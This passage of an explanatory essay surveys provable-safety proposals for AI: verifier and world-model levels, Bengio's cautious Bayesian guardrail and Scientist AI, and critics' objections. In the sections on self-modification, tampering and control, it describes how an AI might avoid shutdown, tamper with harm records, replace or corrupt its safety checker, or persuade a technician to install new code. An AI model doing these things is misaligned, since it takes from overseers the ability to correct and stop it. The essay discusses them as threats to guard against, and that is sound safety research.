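| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes specific human-made models seriously enough |
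| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |

The tank's model fits Level 3, since an engineer can audit it but nobody has derived the limit of 0.1 from physics. Level 4 is much more ambitious. It would rely on existing theories of physics being accurate in ordinary conditions, and the specification would have to keep the system within those conditions. According to the paper, this would probably take an immense amount of computation. Designers can use different levels in one system, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

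The text sets no minimum level of world model for GS AI, although a chart colours existing proposals green if they count as GS AI, yellow if they may and red if they do not. Level 0 cannot count, because it has neither a world model nor a specification that works without one. Level 2 evidently can, since the paper places Bengio's approach there and lists that approach among the central examples of GS AI. The paper grades specifications on a separate, similar scale.

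The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10.

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 and 2 | Improvised tests (1) or a standard set of tests (2) |
| 3 | Tests that a program generates at random from templates |
| 4 and 5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failure, from outside the system (4) or using its internal states as well (5) |
| 6 and 7 | Methods that would eventually cover every possible input if they ran for ever (6), starting where failures seem most likely (7) |
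| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a given time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero in the model |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The tank's proof is at Level 10. Level 8 is less demanding than it may seem. For example, a program working through every input of the repaired midpoint program, at a billion a second, could correctly report after a day that it had covered about 0.004% of them.

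Skalse and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10, but their definition also includes "asymptotic" guarantees, which belong to Levels 6 and 7. An asymptotic guarantee describes what would happen with unlimited computing time, so it is of little use to someone who has to decide today whether to run a system. The label "guaranteed safe" therefore covers assurances of very different strength.

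The paper's examples need world models of very different scope. For verifying an AI translation of a program from one language to another, the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. An AI system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate would need a model of the climate, and a diagnostic system would need a model of human physiology. The paper does not claim that anyone has such models in a form suitable for proofs.

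The 2024 framework makes an economic argument for pursuing these guarantees. A developer who relies on thorough testing has to pay for it again with every new system. Once people have written good specifications and built scalable verifiers, checking another system might cost much less, and companies would have less reason to skip it.

### People in the model, and what to do when the model is wrong

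Skalse and colleagues pointed out that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an AGI and would be hard to interpret. They suggested modelling people nondeterministically instead. The model then includes every action a person might take, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. The tank's disturbance already works this way. The proof allows for someone opening a tap at the worst possible moment, so it doesn't require predicting when people will want water.

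This works well when physical limits keep the list short. A delivery cart that needs one second to stop can assume a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to two metres a second, and leave two metres of room beyond its own stopping distance. With a chatbot, the list of things a user might do after reading almost any answer includes terrible ones. A verifier that allowed for all of them would reject nearly every answer, so the designers would have to rule some reactions out, and so rely on a theory of human behaviour again.

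The paper also recommends checking the world model while the system runs. In the tank example, a monitor can calculate the disturbance by subtracting the old level and the flow from the new level. A disturbance of 0.2 means the model is wrong, and if it occurs when the tank is half full, the monitor detects the error before any harm is done. But if the first large disturbance comes when level + u is 9.9, the monitor detects the error only as the tank overflows.

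After a warning, some other controller has to take over. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so Skalse and colleagues wanted a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has its own world model with weaker assumptions. The tank's fallback also needs weaker assumptions. It steers towards 5, which always puts level + u between 1 and 9, so the tank stays in range even if disturbances reach 1, ten times the limit in the main proof. However, the fallback does nothing useful with the water.

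Designers can also limit how long each guarantee has to last. At the end of a fixed period, the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the chance of a disturbance above 0.1 is 1 in 10,000 at each step. The tank's guarantee then holds with probability at least 99% for 100 steps and about 90% for 1,000, but the lower bound for 100,000 steps is almost zero. Ten periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one of 1,000, unless the engineers learn something between periods and correct the model.

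### Bengio's version: a bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018, wanted a safeguard that does not depend on one trusted model. His *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) begins with a weakness of ordinary training. A network trained to fit data in effect settles on one explanation of that data, although many others may fit equally well. Where these explanations lead to different predictions, the network can be confidently wrong, possibly about whether an action would kill people.

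He proposed keeping every plausible explanation of the data D. Each explanation, or hypothesis H, would be something like a computer program that predicts D. Before seeing any data, the AI gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that H assigned to the data and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities P(H | D). The AI must reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action would cause major harm. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the remaining actions are safe.

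The tank example shows how the cautious rule differs from taking an average. Suppose past records leave two theories. Under the "calm" theory, which has a posterior of 95%, disturbances never exceed 0.1. Under the "stormy" theory, which has a posterior of 5%, raising the level to 9.9 has a 40% chance of causing an overflow. The average risk is 2%, which a controller with a risk limit of 5% would accept. Under the cautious rule, the controller would use the stormy theory's 40% and reject the action.

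Ideally, a network would prove that no plausible hypothesis predicts serious harm, and Dalrymple planned to work on this. The alternative is to search well for a plausible hypothesis that does predict serious harm, and to gain some confidence if none is found. This has the same weakness as red-teaming, because the search can miss a theory just as red-teaming can miss an input.

Bengio was most worried about plausible hypotheses that the network misses. A missing hypothesis can make the AI confidently wrong about harm, while an incorrect extra one only makes it more cautious than necessary. Sampling from the network does not reveal the gap, because the network gives the missing hypothesis almost no probability. He suggested making the AI consider every theory in the scientific literature. Their descriptions would be short, since a program can cite a published theory instead of spelling it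 out. If this worked, the AI would overlook only hypotheses that people had overlooked too.

Later that year Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proved guarantees for two versions of the cautious rule. One applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed source. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm the theory predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the risk that theory predicts is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

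The other theorem, which matters more in practice, allows the source of the data to change. List the theories from most to least plausible. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk predicted by any theory on the shortlist is never below the true risk, at any time, provided that

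α < δ × P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is the weight that the true theory had before any data.

The proof relies on a limit to how badly evidence can mislead someone who gave the truth some weight at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting weight, so it stays above α if α is set below that level. Posteriors add up to 1, so any theory with a posterior above α makes the shortlist. The true theory is therefore on it, and the highest prediction on the list is at least as high as the true theory's. In the tank example, the two theories start with equal weight and δ is 5%, so α has to be below 0.025. The stormy theory has a posterior of 5%, so it stays on the list and the bound is 40%.

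Both theorems assume that the true theory is on the AI's list and that the AI gave it some probability from the start. They also assume exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for complex theories. The method needs a process that produces information about harm, though not a formally specified safety constraint. An agent might tamper with the records this process produces so that harm no longer shows up in them. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that "harm happened" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data until the recording fails, so a small enough α keeps both theories on the shortlist. If one of them counts tampering as harm, the AI could avoid tampering even the first time.

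They tested the rules in a small game. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and each choice gives a random reward. The average rewards depend on ten hidden binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the game explodes and ends, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

Over 10,000 games, a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed almost no explosions if its risk limit was low enough. One that averaged over the theories also prevented explosions at low limits but allowed frequent ones at higher limits. The performance of the guardrail from the second theorem depended heavily on α. It blocked little when α was near 1, and the game often exploded. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it did about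 as well as plain averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem requires the very cautious setting, because with 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.00005. A useful agent in this game therefore probably had to give up the guarantee, even under ideal conditions, with the true theory on the list and harm defined exactly. Bengio and colleagues listed excessive caution among their open problems. Another was that a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

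### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his team developed the idea into a plan for "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. They identified three properties of agents: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence. Its only output would be its best estimate of a probability, so it could not choose among outputs, and its training would avoid giving it goals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that, besides doing research, it could serve as a guardrail for any agent, however that agent was built.

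In July 2026, Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published a more detailed argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It proposed labelling the training data so that the AI can distinguish what people have said from what is true. Most text is labelled as a record that somebody made a claim. Only such things as direct measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the AI has to explain why they wrote it, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a group with false beliefs would explain it better than a flat Earth would. Users could then ask whether a statement is true, instead of what a person would say about it.

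The 2026 paper also requires that training never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Training a weather model to match past records does not reward it for causing rain. If its developers instead kept whichever version led to the best events after release, they would be selecting for influence over events. When the predictor is in use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too far above the risk from withholding it.

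The main theorem in the 2026 paper is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

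These numbers are invented, and the theorem does not supply real ones. The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argued that R is tiny because a harmful plan needs many coordinated errors, each of which makes something dangerous look safe. If a plan needed 30 independent errors and each had a 10% chance, the chance of all 30 would be 1 in 10³⁰. But the errors may have a common cause, as with the camera and the scanner in fog. A predictor that is wrong about one general principle could make all 30 at once. Bengio and colleagues expected C to be small because training contains no signal about consequences, but the theorem has to assume a limit on C.

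The 2024 theorems bounded the risk under the true theory, provided that it was on the list. The 2026 theorem instead measures danger by the exact posterior, the best judgement that the data and the starting weights allow. A predictor can therefore satisfy the theorem and still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. Bengio and colleagues excluded this problem from their theorem, along with deliberate misuse and manipulative queries. They specified only the requirements for labelling the data and left the algorithm to later work.

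It is also unclear how far Scientist AI would depart from current practice. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it only requires changing the training objective and how the data is processed. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that most safety-by-design methods either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models.

Companies want agents as well as predictors, so Bengio plans to build an agent by using the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He acknowledged in the interview that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. His partial solution is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can refuse when the estimated reliability is low. The 2026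 theorem's guarantee covers only the predictor, not an agent built on it.

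## What the later proposals kept from 2015 and what they changed

The central theorem of the 2024 framework is recognisably the one in the 2015 agenda: a system behaves acceptably as long as certain things are true of the world. The later proposals differ in method because they call for proofs about different things. Some researchers had also worked on the problem throughout, so calling the later proposals a return to 2015 is fair only as a description of the theorem.

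### Separate plans that converged

Russell and Tegmark helped write both the 2015 agenda and the 2024 framework, but the later authors did not present their work as a revival of that agenda. Tegmark and Omohundro traced their approach to a 2013 paper by Omohundro and to talks by Tegmark in 2018 and Omohundro in 2023. They also credited Russell, among others, with making a strong case for using proof-carrying code in AI safety. The research plans that Skalse and colleagues listed as central examples of guaranteed safe AI date from 2020 onwards.

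Four of the framework's authors noticed the similarities in their plans at the Bletchley summit, which the acknowledgements call a "key causal factor" in the paper. This suggests that the paper came from separate lines of work converging more than from a group returning to an old plan.

The parts nevertheless match up fairly well.

| 2015 agenda | Proposals of 2023 and 2024 | How close the match is |
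|---|---|---|
| Assumption φ | World model | Close, though the model also describes what the system's actions do |
| Requirement ψ | Safety specification | Close, though the specification may allow a small probability of harm |
| Theorem "if φ, then ψ" | The verifier's output | Close, though the output may be a bound or an estimate |
| Guarantees that combine across components | Proofs about parts, down to the chip | Close, though the later proofs also cover physical devices |
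| Security | Provably compliant hardware | Partial |
| "Containers" for AI systems | Gatekeeper | Partial, since a gatekeeper checks each output instead of limiting the channels |
| Control | Monitors and backup controllers | Loose |

For Russell and colleagues, security mostly meant keeping intruders out. One of their examples was SAFE, a DARPA programme to design hardware and software together so that attackers would find fewer flaws to exploit. They considered attacks from "within", by the AI system itself, only in the long-term half of their agenda, where they suggested containers for systems that might misbehave. Tegmark and Omohundro focused mainly on attacks by the AI itself. Their hardware is supposed to restrain the AI and its users as well as outsiders.

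The approach to control changed more. The 2015 agenda focused on human control and named automated vehicles as a good place to study how a machine hands control to a person. It also called for research on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to avoid being shut down or given a new purpose. An AI system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid both, because it can't finish the task afterwards. In the 2024 framework, a monitor hands control to another controller, without necessarily involving a person. Skalse and colleagues also suggested AI chips with a time limit or a remote kill switch, which would stop the system whether or not it was corrigible, as long as it could not disable them.

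### Verified AI, from 2016 to 2022

Some researchers in formal methods kept working on the subject. In July 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) set out what prevented engineers from proving AI systems correct. All three researchers worked at Berkeley, as Russell does, and they cited the 2015 open letter. In their account, a verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ, and outputs yes or no. E corresponds to φ in the 2015 theorem, and Φ to ψ. They argued that verifying AI is difficult even before anyone attempts a proof, because S, E and Φ are all hard to write down.

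Their main example was a car. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that matter. The usual remedy is a model that allows for more than will actually happen, like the range of disturbances in the water tank. On a city street, this produces too many false alarms, because the verifier can nearly always find an accident if other drivers may do anything.

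Seshia and colleagues proposed that software start from Φ and search for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee it. These should be as weak as possible, but also simple enough for the car to check while driving and to explain to a driver. The water tank shows why the weakest assumption is not always the best. At each step, the weakest assumption that keeps the tank safe is that the disturbance does not push the level out of range. A monitor would detect a failure of this assumption only once the tank was overflowing or empty. The stronger assumption, that disturbances never exceed 0.1, can fail while the tank is half full, which leaves time to react.

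Specification was another challenge. Nobody knows how to define in logic which images contain a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a pedestrian detector is correct. Seshia and colleagues recommended specifying the whole car instead, for instance with a requirement that it keep a minimum distance from every object, which doesn't involve images or learning.

The other three challenges in the 2016 list were modelling systems that learn, generating data to train and test them, and making verification work at scale. A learned component is hard to model even after training has stopped, and harder if it continues to learn in use. Test data must be random but also legal and realistic. As for scale, no algorithm can always decide whether some systems that combine digital decisions with continuous motion will reach a given state. Seshia and colleagues concluded that engineers would have to find easier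 classes of problem or settle for methods that are incomplete or even unsound.

A revised version merged data generation and scale into one challenge, "computational engines", and added another, designing systems that are correct by construction. According to that version, such design would be difficult or impossible in many settings, including driving. For those settings, it recommended combining proofs made in advance with checks while the system runs, and pairing a complex, error-prone module with a simple, verified backup.

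The journal version appeared in the July 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, and Seshia discusses it in CACM's video *Toward Verified AI*. It keeps the revised challenges and offers three principles for each, fifteen in all. Its goal is more modest, having changed from "provably correct" systems in 2016 to systems with "strong, ideally provable" assurances. It also gives a better idea of how many inputs are possible. The number of different images that a colour camera with 1,000 by 600 pixels can produce has over four million digits. The article therefore recommends searching through meaningful features, such as the colour of cars or the time of day, and generating images from those.

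Seshia became a core author of the 2024 framework, which adopts several of these ideas, including a way to combine guarantees when some components have no specification. Under the 2015 agenda, each component would come with its own theorem. A pedestrian detector has no specification, so software has to work out what the rest of the car needs from it. For example, a car that can stop within 30 metres may not need its detector to be right about someone 200 metres away. Researchers in this line of work had never stopped pursuing verification.

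### From correct decisions to safe outcomes

The biggest change is in how the proposals treat a system's environment. In 2015, Russell and colleagues suggested proving that a system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids modelling its real environment. Skalse and colleagues wanted guarantees about outcomes, and guaranteeing most outcomes requires a model of the environment.

The older kind of proof could show that a delivery cart always obeys its sensor. It didn't depend on the sensor's error rate, but it also didn't rule out collisions with people the sensor misses. A guarantee about collisions needs a model that includes the error rate. If the sensor misses one person in 10,000 and the cart meets 50 people a day, the model predicts a miss about every 200 days. Engineers can then see that the cart needs a second sensor or a lower speed. But somebody has to measure the error rate,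 and a dirty lens could double it.

The 2015 agenda contained both approaches, since its theorem includes an assumption about the environment. The later proposals adopt the one that is harder to carry out but more useful if it works.

### From verifying agents to verifying outputs

In 2015, researchers hoped to verify the agent's own design, module by module. That requires a design that people understand, which large neural networks do not have. The later proposals largely avoid this requirement by checking what the agent produces, as the gatekeeper on the water tank does.

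A proof about the repaired midpoint program covers every pair of numbers in advance, whereas an output checker tests each answer without anyone needing to inspect the code. For numbers a and b, the answer m is correct exactly when a + b − 2m equals 0 or 1. The checker must use enough bits to avoid overflow itself. For 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the original program returns −397,483,648. The checker calculates 4,294,967,296 and rejects the answer.

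The user still has no midpoint, however, because checking outputs only blocks bad answers, while a proof about the program guarantees a correct answer every time. The check also has to run again for every output, quickly enough to be useful. It is this easy only because "midpoint" has an exact definition and the answer has no further consequences to consider. To check a plan for stabilising the climate, a verifier would have to follow its effects over decades.

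The 2024 framework allows proofs about agents, and it includes methods for verifying neural networks and for training them to meet a specification. But its guarantees no longer depend on such proofs, which is probably the main reason people could propose provable safety for systems as opaque as today's.

Probability bounds also gained a larger role. The 2015 agenda's definition of verification already allowed statistical guarantees, but the bounds it discussed limited how often a learner makes mistakes. The bounds in the 2024 framework can limit the probability of harm itself, so somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Skalse and colleagues suggested that society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A limit of one accident per million journeys, for example, would allow ten accidents on average over ten million journeys.

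The other change is that AI would write the proofs instead of people. The 2015 agenda's best example of a verified system was seL4, which people produced with what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort". They expected AI to do such work rapidly and at scale. As evidence, they cited an OpenAI system that proved 56.5% of theorems in the Metamath language in 2020 and a Meta system that reached 82.6% in 2022. People had already proved those theorems, and proving properties of a new operating system is a different task.

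A powerful prover could itself be dangerous. Skalse and colleagues proposed training one only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with theorem-proving software. It would then know little about the outside world and have no direct way to act on it. But it also could not help much with writing world models or safety specifications, which require knowledge of the world.

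### What became of the difficulties named in 2015

The later proposals avoid several of the 2015 agenda's main difficulties but solve none of them outright. One difficulty was that guarantees for learning systems need impractical amounts of data, in the billions of examples. With a gatekeeper, the safety guarantee does not depend on how often the network makes mistakes, so it does not require that much data, the missing "algebra" of agent designs, or a proof that the network's training code is correct. The data problem returns if the world model is itself learned from data, because the model then has to be right about situations that the data do not cover, and the bounds available in 2015 could not establish that.

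Self-modification is more complicated. The obstacle in 2015 was that an agent reasoning in a theory T cannot use T to justify trusting a successor that also reasons in T. Suppose instead that a fixed checker allows an action only if it comes with a proof in T that the action is safe. The AI system builds a successor, which builds another, and so on for a hundred generations.

1. Every action goes through the same checker, whichever generation proposes it.
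2. The checker accepts only actions that T proves safe.
3. The people who installed the checker have decided to trust T, so they can trust every action that it accepts.

No generation has to justify trusting the next one, and T never has to prove its own consistency, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle here. T is part of the trusted base, as it is in a proof about seL4. The checker can also be small enough for a person to read.

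This argument fails at step 1 if the AI system can replace the checker. Suppose it proposes a faster one. Before accepting the replacement, the old checker would need a proof in T that everything the new checker accepts is safe. If the new checker also accepts proofs in T, Löb's theorem rules out such a general proof unless T is inconsistent. The engineers can instead ask for a proof of something weaker, that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject. This is a statement about two programs that T may well be able to prove, and people who trust the old checker would then have the same reason to trust the new one. But a checker that uses a stronger theory would fail this test because it accepts some proofs that the old one rejects, so people would have to decide for themselves whether to trust it.

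An AI system might also change the checker without permission, perhaps by flipping bits in the checker's memory or persuading a technician to install new code. A specification that only mentions the water level in a tank would not forbid this, so it has to protect the checker too. Tegmark and Omohundro relied on secure hardware and meta-contracts, which restrict how anyone can change the rules. This largely replaces a problem in logic with one in computer security, which engineers have more experience with. Engineers would face that problem again with every new generation of chips, particularly if AI systems design the chips.

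The 2015 agenda also warned that satisfying ψ may be harmful when φ is false, as when a cart meets its deadline by driving through a crowd. The 2024 framework made some progress on this problem. In its self-driving example, the backup controller has fewer requirements as well as weaker assumptions. The cart's backup could drop the deadline and only have to stop safely. This still works only if the monitor detects the crowd in time.

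The remaining difficulties have mostly not changed since Russell and colleagues described them in 2015. Nobody can verify that a specification captures what people want, although AI might help people to criticise drafts. There is still no general theory linking specifications to physical states of affairs. The 2024 framework's most ambitious answer is a world model that provably follows from the laws of physics, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to people also depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical laws alone and that must be inferred from observations.

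## Critics who say proofs stop at the model, and the replies

The remark about toxic molecules is in a footnote in the 2024 framework. Critics think it should be central to the discussion, because most of the dangers people fear from AI involve human bodies, human minds and other things that nobody can deduce from physics.

Andrew Dickson made this case at length in his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He expected proofs to keep removing bugs from important software, but not to give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, takes a similar view in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million programmers use, and wants formal verification to be one method among several.

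Hatfield-Dodds objects to verifying large AI models directly because even a small one has a few billion parameters, far too many for existing tools. Supporters mostly agree, so they would check a system's outputs or replace the network with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks that building AI only to answer questions offers little protection, since a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry that action out. The rest of the dispute is mainly about the world model.

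### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's basic objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not physical machines. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that part of the landing computer's design was free of bugs for every legal input. The proof did not cover the descent itself or the effects of a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software. About half of these missions have failed, so on those figures perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

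He also pointed out that proving a car or drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars, and none sells a car with such a proof. This is fair evidence that the problem is hard, though it comes from a period when people had to write most proofs by hand.

Omohundro replied that the world has about five million bridges, many of them centuries old. Engineers build them from equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and know roughly where those rules stop applying. An AI system could design a bridge and attach a proof that the design follows every rule, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that guarantees will only ever cover rough approximations "over short periods of time", because an approximate model can be reliable for a century if it has enough margin.

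Bridge design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Another participant in the discussion said he could easily design a bridge that obeys the rules and collapses, by finding what the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and wanted formal guarantees against every attack open to a specified class of attackers. Such guarantees require a list of what the attackers can do, which a bridge engineer's handbook doesn't contain.

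The two sides also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in March 2024, killing six people, after a container ship lost power and hit it. One participant asked at what level of detail an engineer would prove that a ship keeps its power. The proof is hopeless at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro answered that nobody can prevent every physical failure, but that engineers can limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do. This aim is reasonable but much weaker than making harm as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

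### Whether anyone has the rules

According to Dickson, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagreed about physics. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience, which excludes things like black holes and the early universe.

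In the long argument about ice that followed, a critic said that someone who knew only those laws, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out how it freezes under high pressure. A participant who had worked on molecular simulation sided with Omohundro, saying that a sufficiently powerful computer would get the freezing point right, but added that he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification. Carroll claims that the rules exist, while a verifier has to calculate with them. Physicists get from particles to a steel beam through a series of approximations, and a proof would need a limit on the error in each.

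Omohundro's argument was stronger when he turned to engineering. Mechanical and electrical engineers already work with precise equations for gears, springs and circuits, and some researchers have begun to write the equations of their fields in Lean. This may be enough for machines made of well-understood parts. Biology is much further behind. Dickson cited a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some viruses take years to cause harm.

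### The DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers, machines that build DNA to order, to operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds said that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not even know what all human DNA does. But a proof of safety for these machines could mean two very different things.

Suppose the property is "the machine never prints a sequence on this list", where the list contains the genomes of smallpox and other known pathogens. This is a property of software, because a program compares each order with the list and starts the printer only if it finds no match. A proof would cover every possible order, much as the proof about the midpoint program covers every pair of numbers. The proof wouldn't need any biology, because the list is text.

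The guarantee is also narrow. Someone could change a few letters so that the order no longer matches the list, and the altered genes might still work, because the genetic code can often spell the same protein building block in several ways. The programmers could reject everything within five letters of a listed stretch, and prove that the program does so, but the proof would not establish whether a sequence with six changes is harmless. A customer might also order short pieces that match nothing on the list and join them at home.

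If the property is "the machine never prints anything harmful", the program has to predict what a new sequence will do inside a cell, a body and a population. No theory of biology can do that for an arbitrary sequence, so even a perfect checker would have nothing to check the order against.

Supporters have asked for both properties. Tegmark and Omohundro mention synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", which is the list property, but in their bioterrorism scenario the design software must prove that its designs are safe for humans. An example in the 2024 framework would keep the risk of harmful applications below a conservative bound, which also depends on the biology. Critics are right that the stronger property is far out of reach, but Dickson passed over the weaker one, as one defender rightly complained.

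Omohundro replied with a compromise. The DNA synthesiser would print only sequences digitally signed by a regulator or safety committee, and tamper-sensing hardware would erase its keys if anyone opened it. Never printing an unsigned sequence is again a property of software and hardware. The committee would judge whether the DNA is safe, and it could make mistakes, so the scheme would not prove safety. It would still be a real improvement on the situation Omohundro described, in which anyone with a few thousand dollars could buy a synthesiser with no controls.

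Dickson's other objection, which applies even to the list, is that a buyer can check a proof about a design but not whether the machine matches that design. Somebody would have to take the machine apart and look for hidden circuits, and anyone with that much access could also add some. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything. The 2024 framework presents proof certificates as a way for parties who distrust each other to agree on safety. For physical systems, those parties would still need inspectors or trustworthy hardware, and nobody has built hardware to the standard Omohundro has in mind.

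The same division exists within software itself. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but it is much harder to prove that the program never sends an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. One participant, who strongly favours proof-carrying code, gave this example to show that protecting a system from the world is easier than protecting the world from a system.

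### Measuring the starting point

Even with a perfect theory, no one can predict anything without knowing the present state of things. Dickson illustrated the difficulty with a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which Google scientists finished in 2024. The map covers about a millionth of the brain and takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the full brain would need 1.4 zettabytes, or over a billion one-terabyte drives, and would still contain errors that people have to correct by hand.

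More precise measurement often improves predictions less than one might expect. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity being predicted after about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend that by only about ten days.

Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't have to simulate the future, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, the total energy

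E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant when nothing disturbs the weight. The first term is never negative, so ½kx² can never exceed E, and x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most one joule of energy, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point for ever. Nobody needs to know where it started, only that the energy was no more than one joule.

This is a strong reply for systems that have such a quantity, and it shows that Dickson was wrong to assume that every guarantee needs a detailed simulation. But someone has to find the quantity, and the proof assumes that nobody pushes the weight. A critic in the same exchange doubted that anything that simple exists for a brain or a large neural network. Omohundro conceded that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said people can still constrain them. That works if the constraint concerns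 something simple, such as whether a door is locked. But if the constraint is that nobody comes to harm after reading an answer, the proof has to cover the reader's brain too.

### Whether better AI supplies what is missing

Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he thought the hard part came earlier, in building models and collecting data. He estimated that experts have already spent millions of hours on the relevant physics, biology and brain science. He thought an AGI would be roughly as capable as another expert, so he did not expect even very large numbers of AGIs to produce the needed models and data soon. A superintelligence might, he argued, but by then it would be too late for the proofs to help.

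The estimate is doubtful, because many tireless experts working at high speed could change a field a great deal. His point about data is better. Omohundro expected AI to translate textbooks, manuals and scientific papers into formal models, which would let a verifier use existing knowledge but would not supply measurements that no one has made. For example, faster reasoning will not shorten the two years it takes to find out whether a substance causes harm after two years.

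Supporters reply more generally that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan must have an accurate model of the world. If it can design a virus that spreads as intended, then a usable model of viruses is possible, and people could use that model or a similar one to check designs. The claim that a subject is too complex to model therefore becomes weaker as AI becomes more able to cause harm with it.

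The argument does show that some accurate models are possible, but an attacker needs only one plan that works and can ignore every sequence it doesn't understand, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every sequence it lets through. An attacker can also succeed by trial and error, or cause a disaster by accident with a poor model. An accurate model in the weights of an untrusted network is of little use to a verifier until somebody extracts it and checks that it is honest.

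Supporters also reply that every safety method relies on some model. A company that tests a chatbot and then releases it assumes that users will behave roughly as the testers did. On this view, a written world model only makes such assumptions visible so that people can dispute them. This refutes the simplest version of the objection, that proofs are worthless because they depend on assumptions. But testing has one advantage. It can expose a system to conditions that nobody thought to include in a formal model, such as fog or black ice when a car is tested on a real road.

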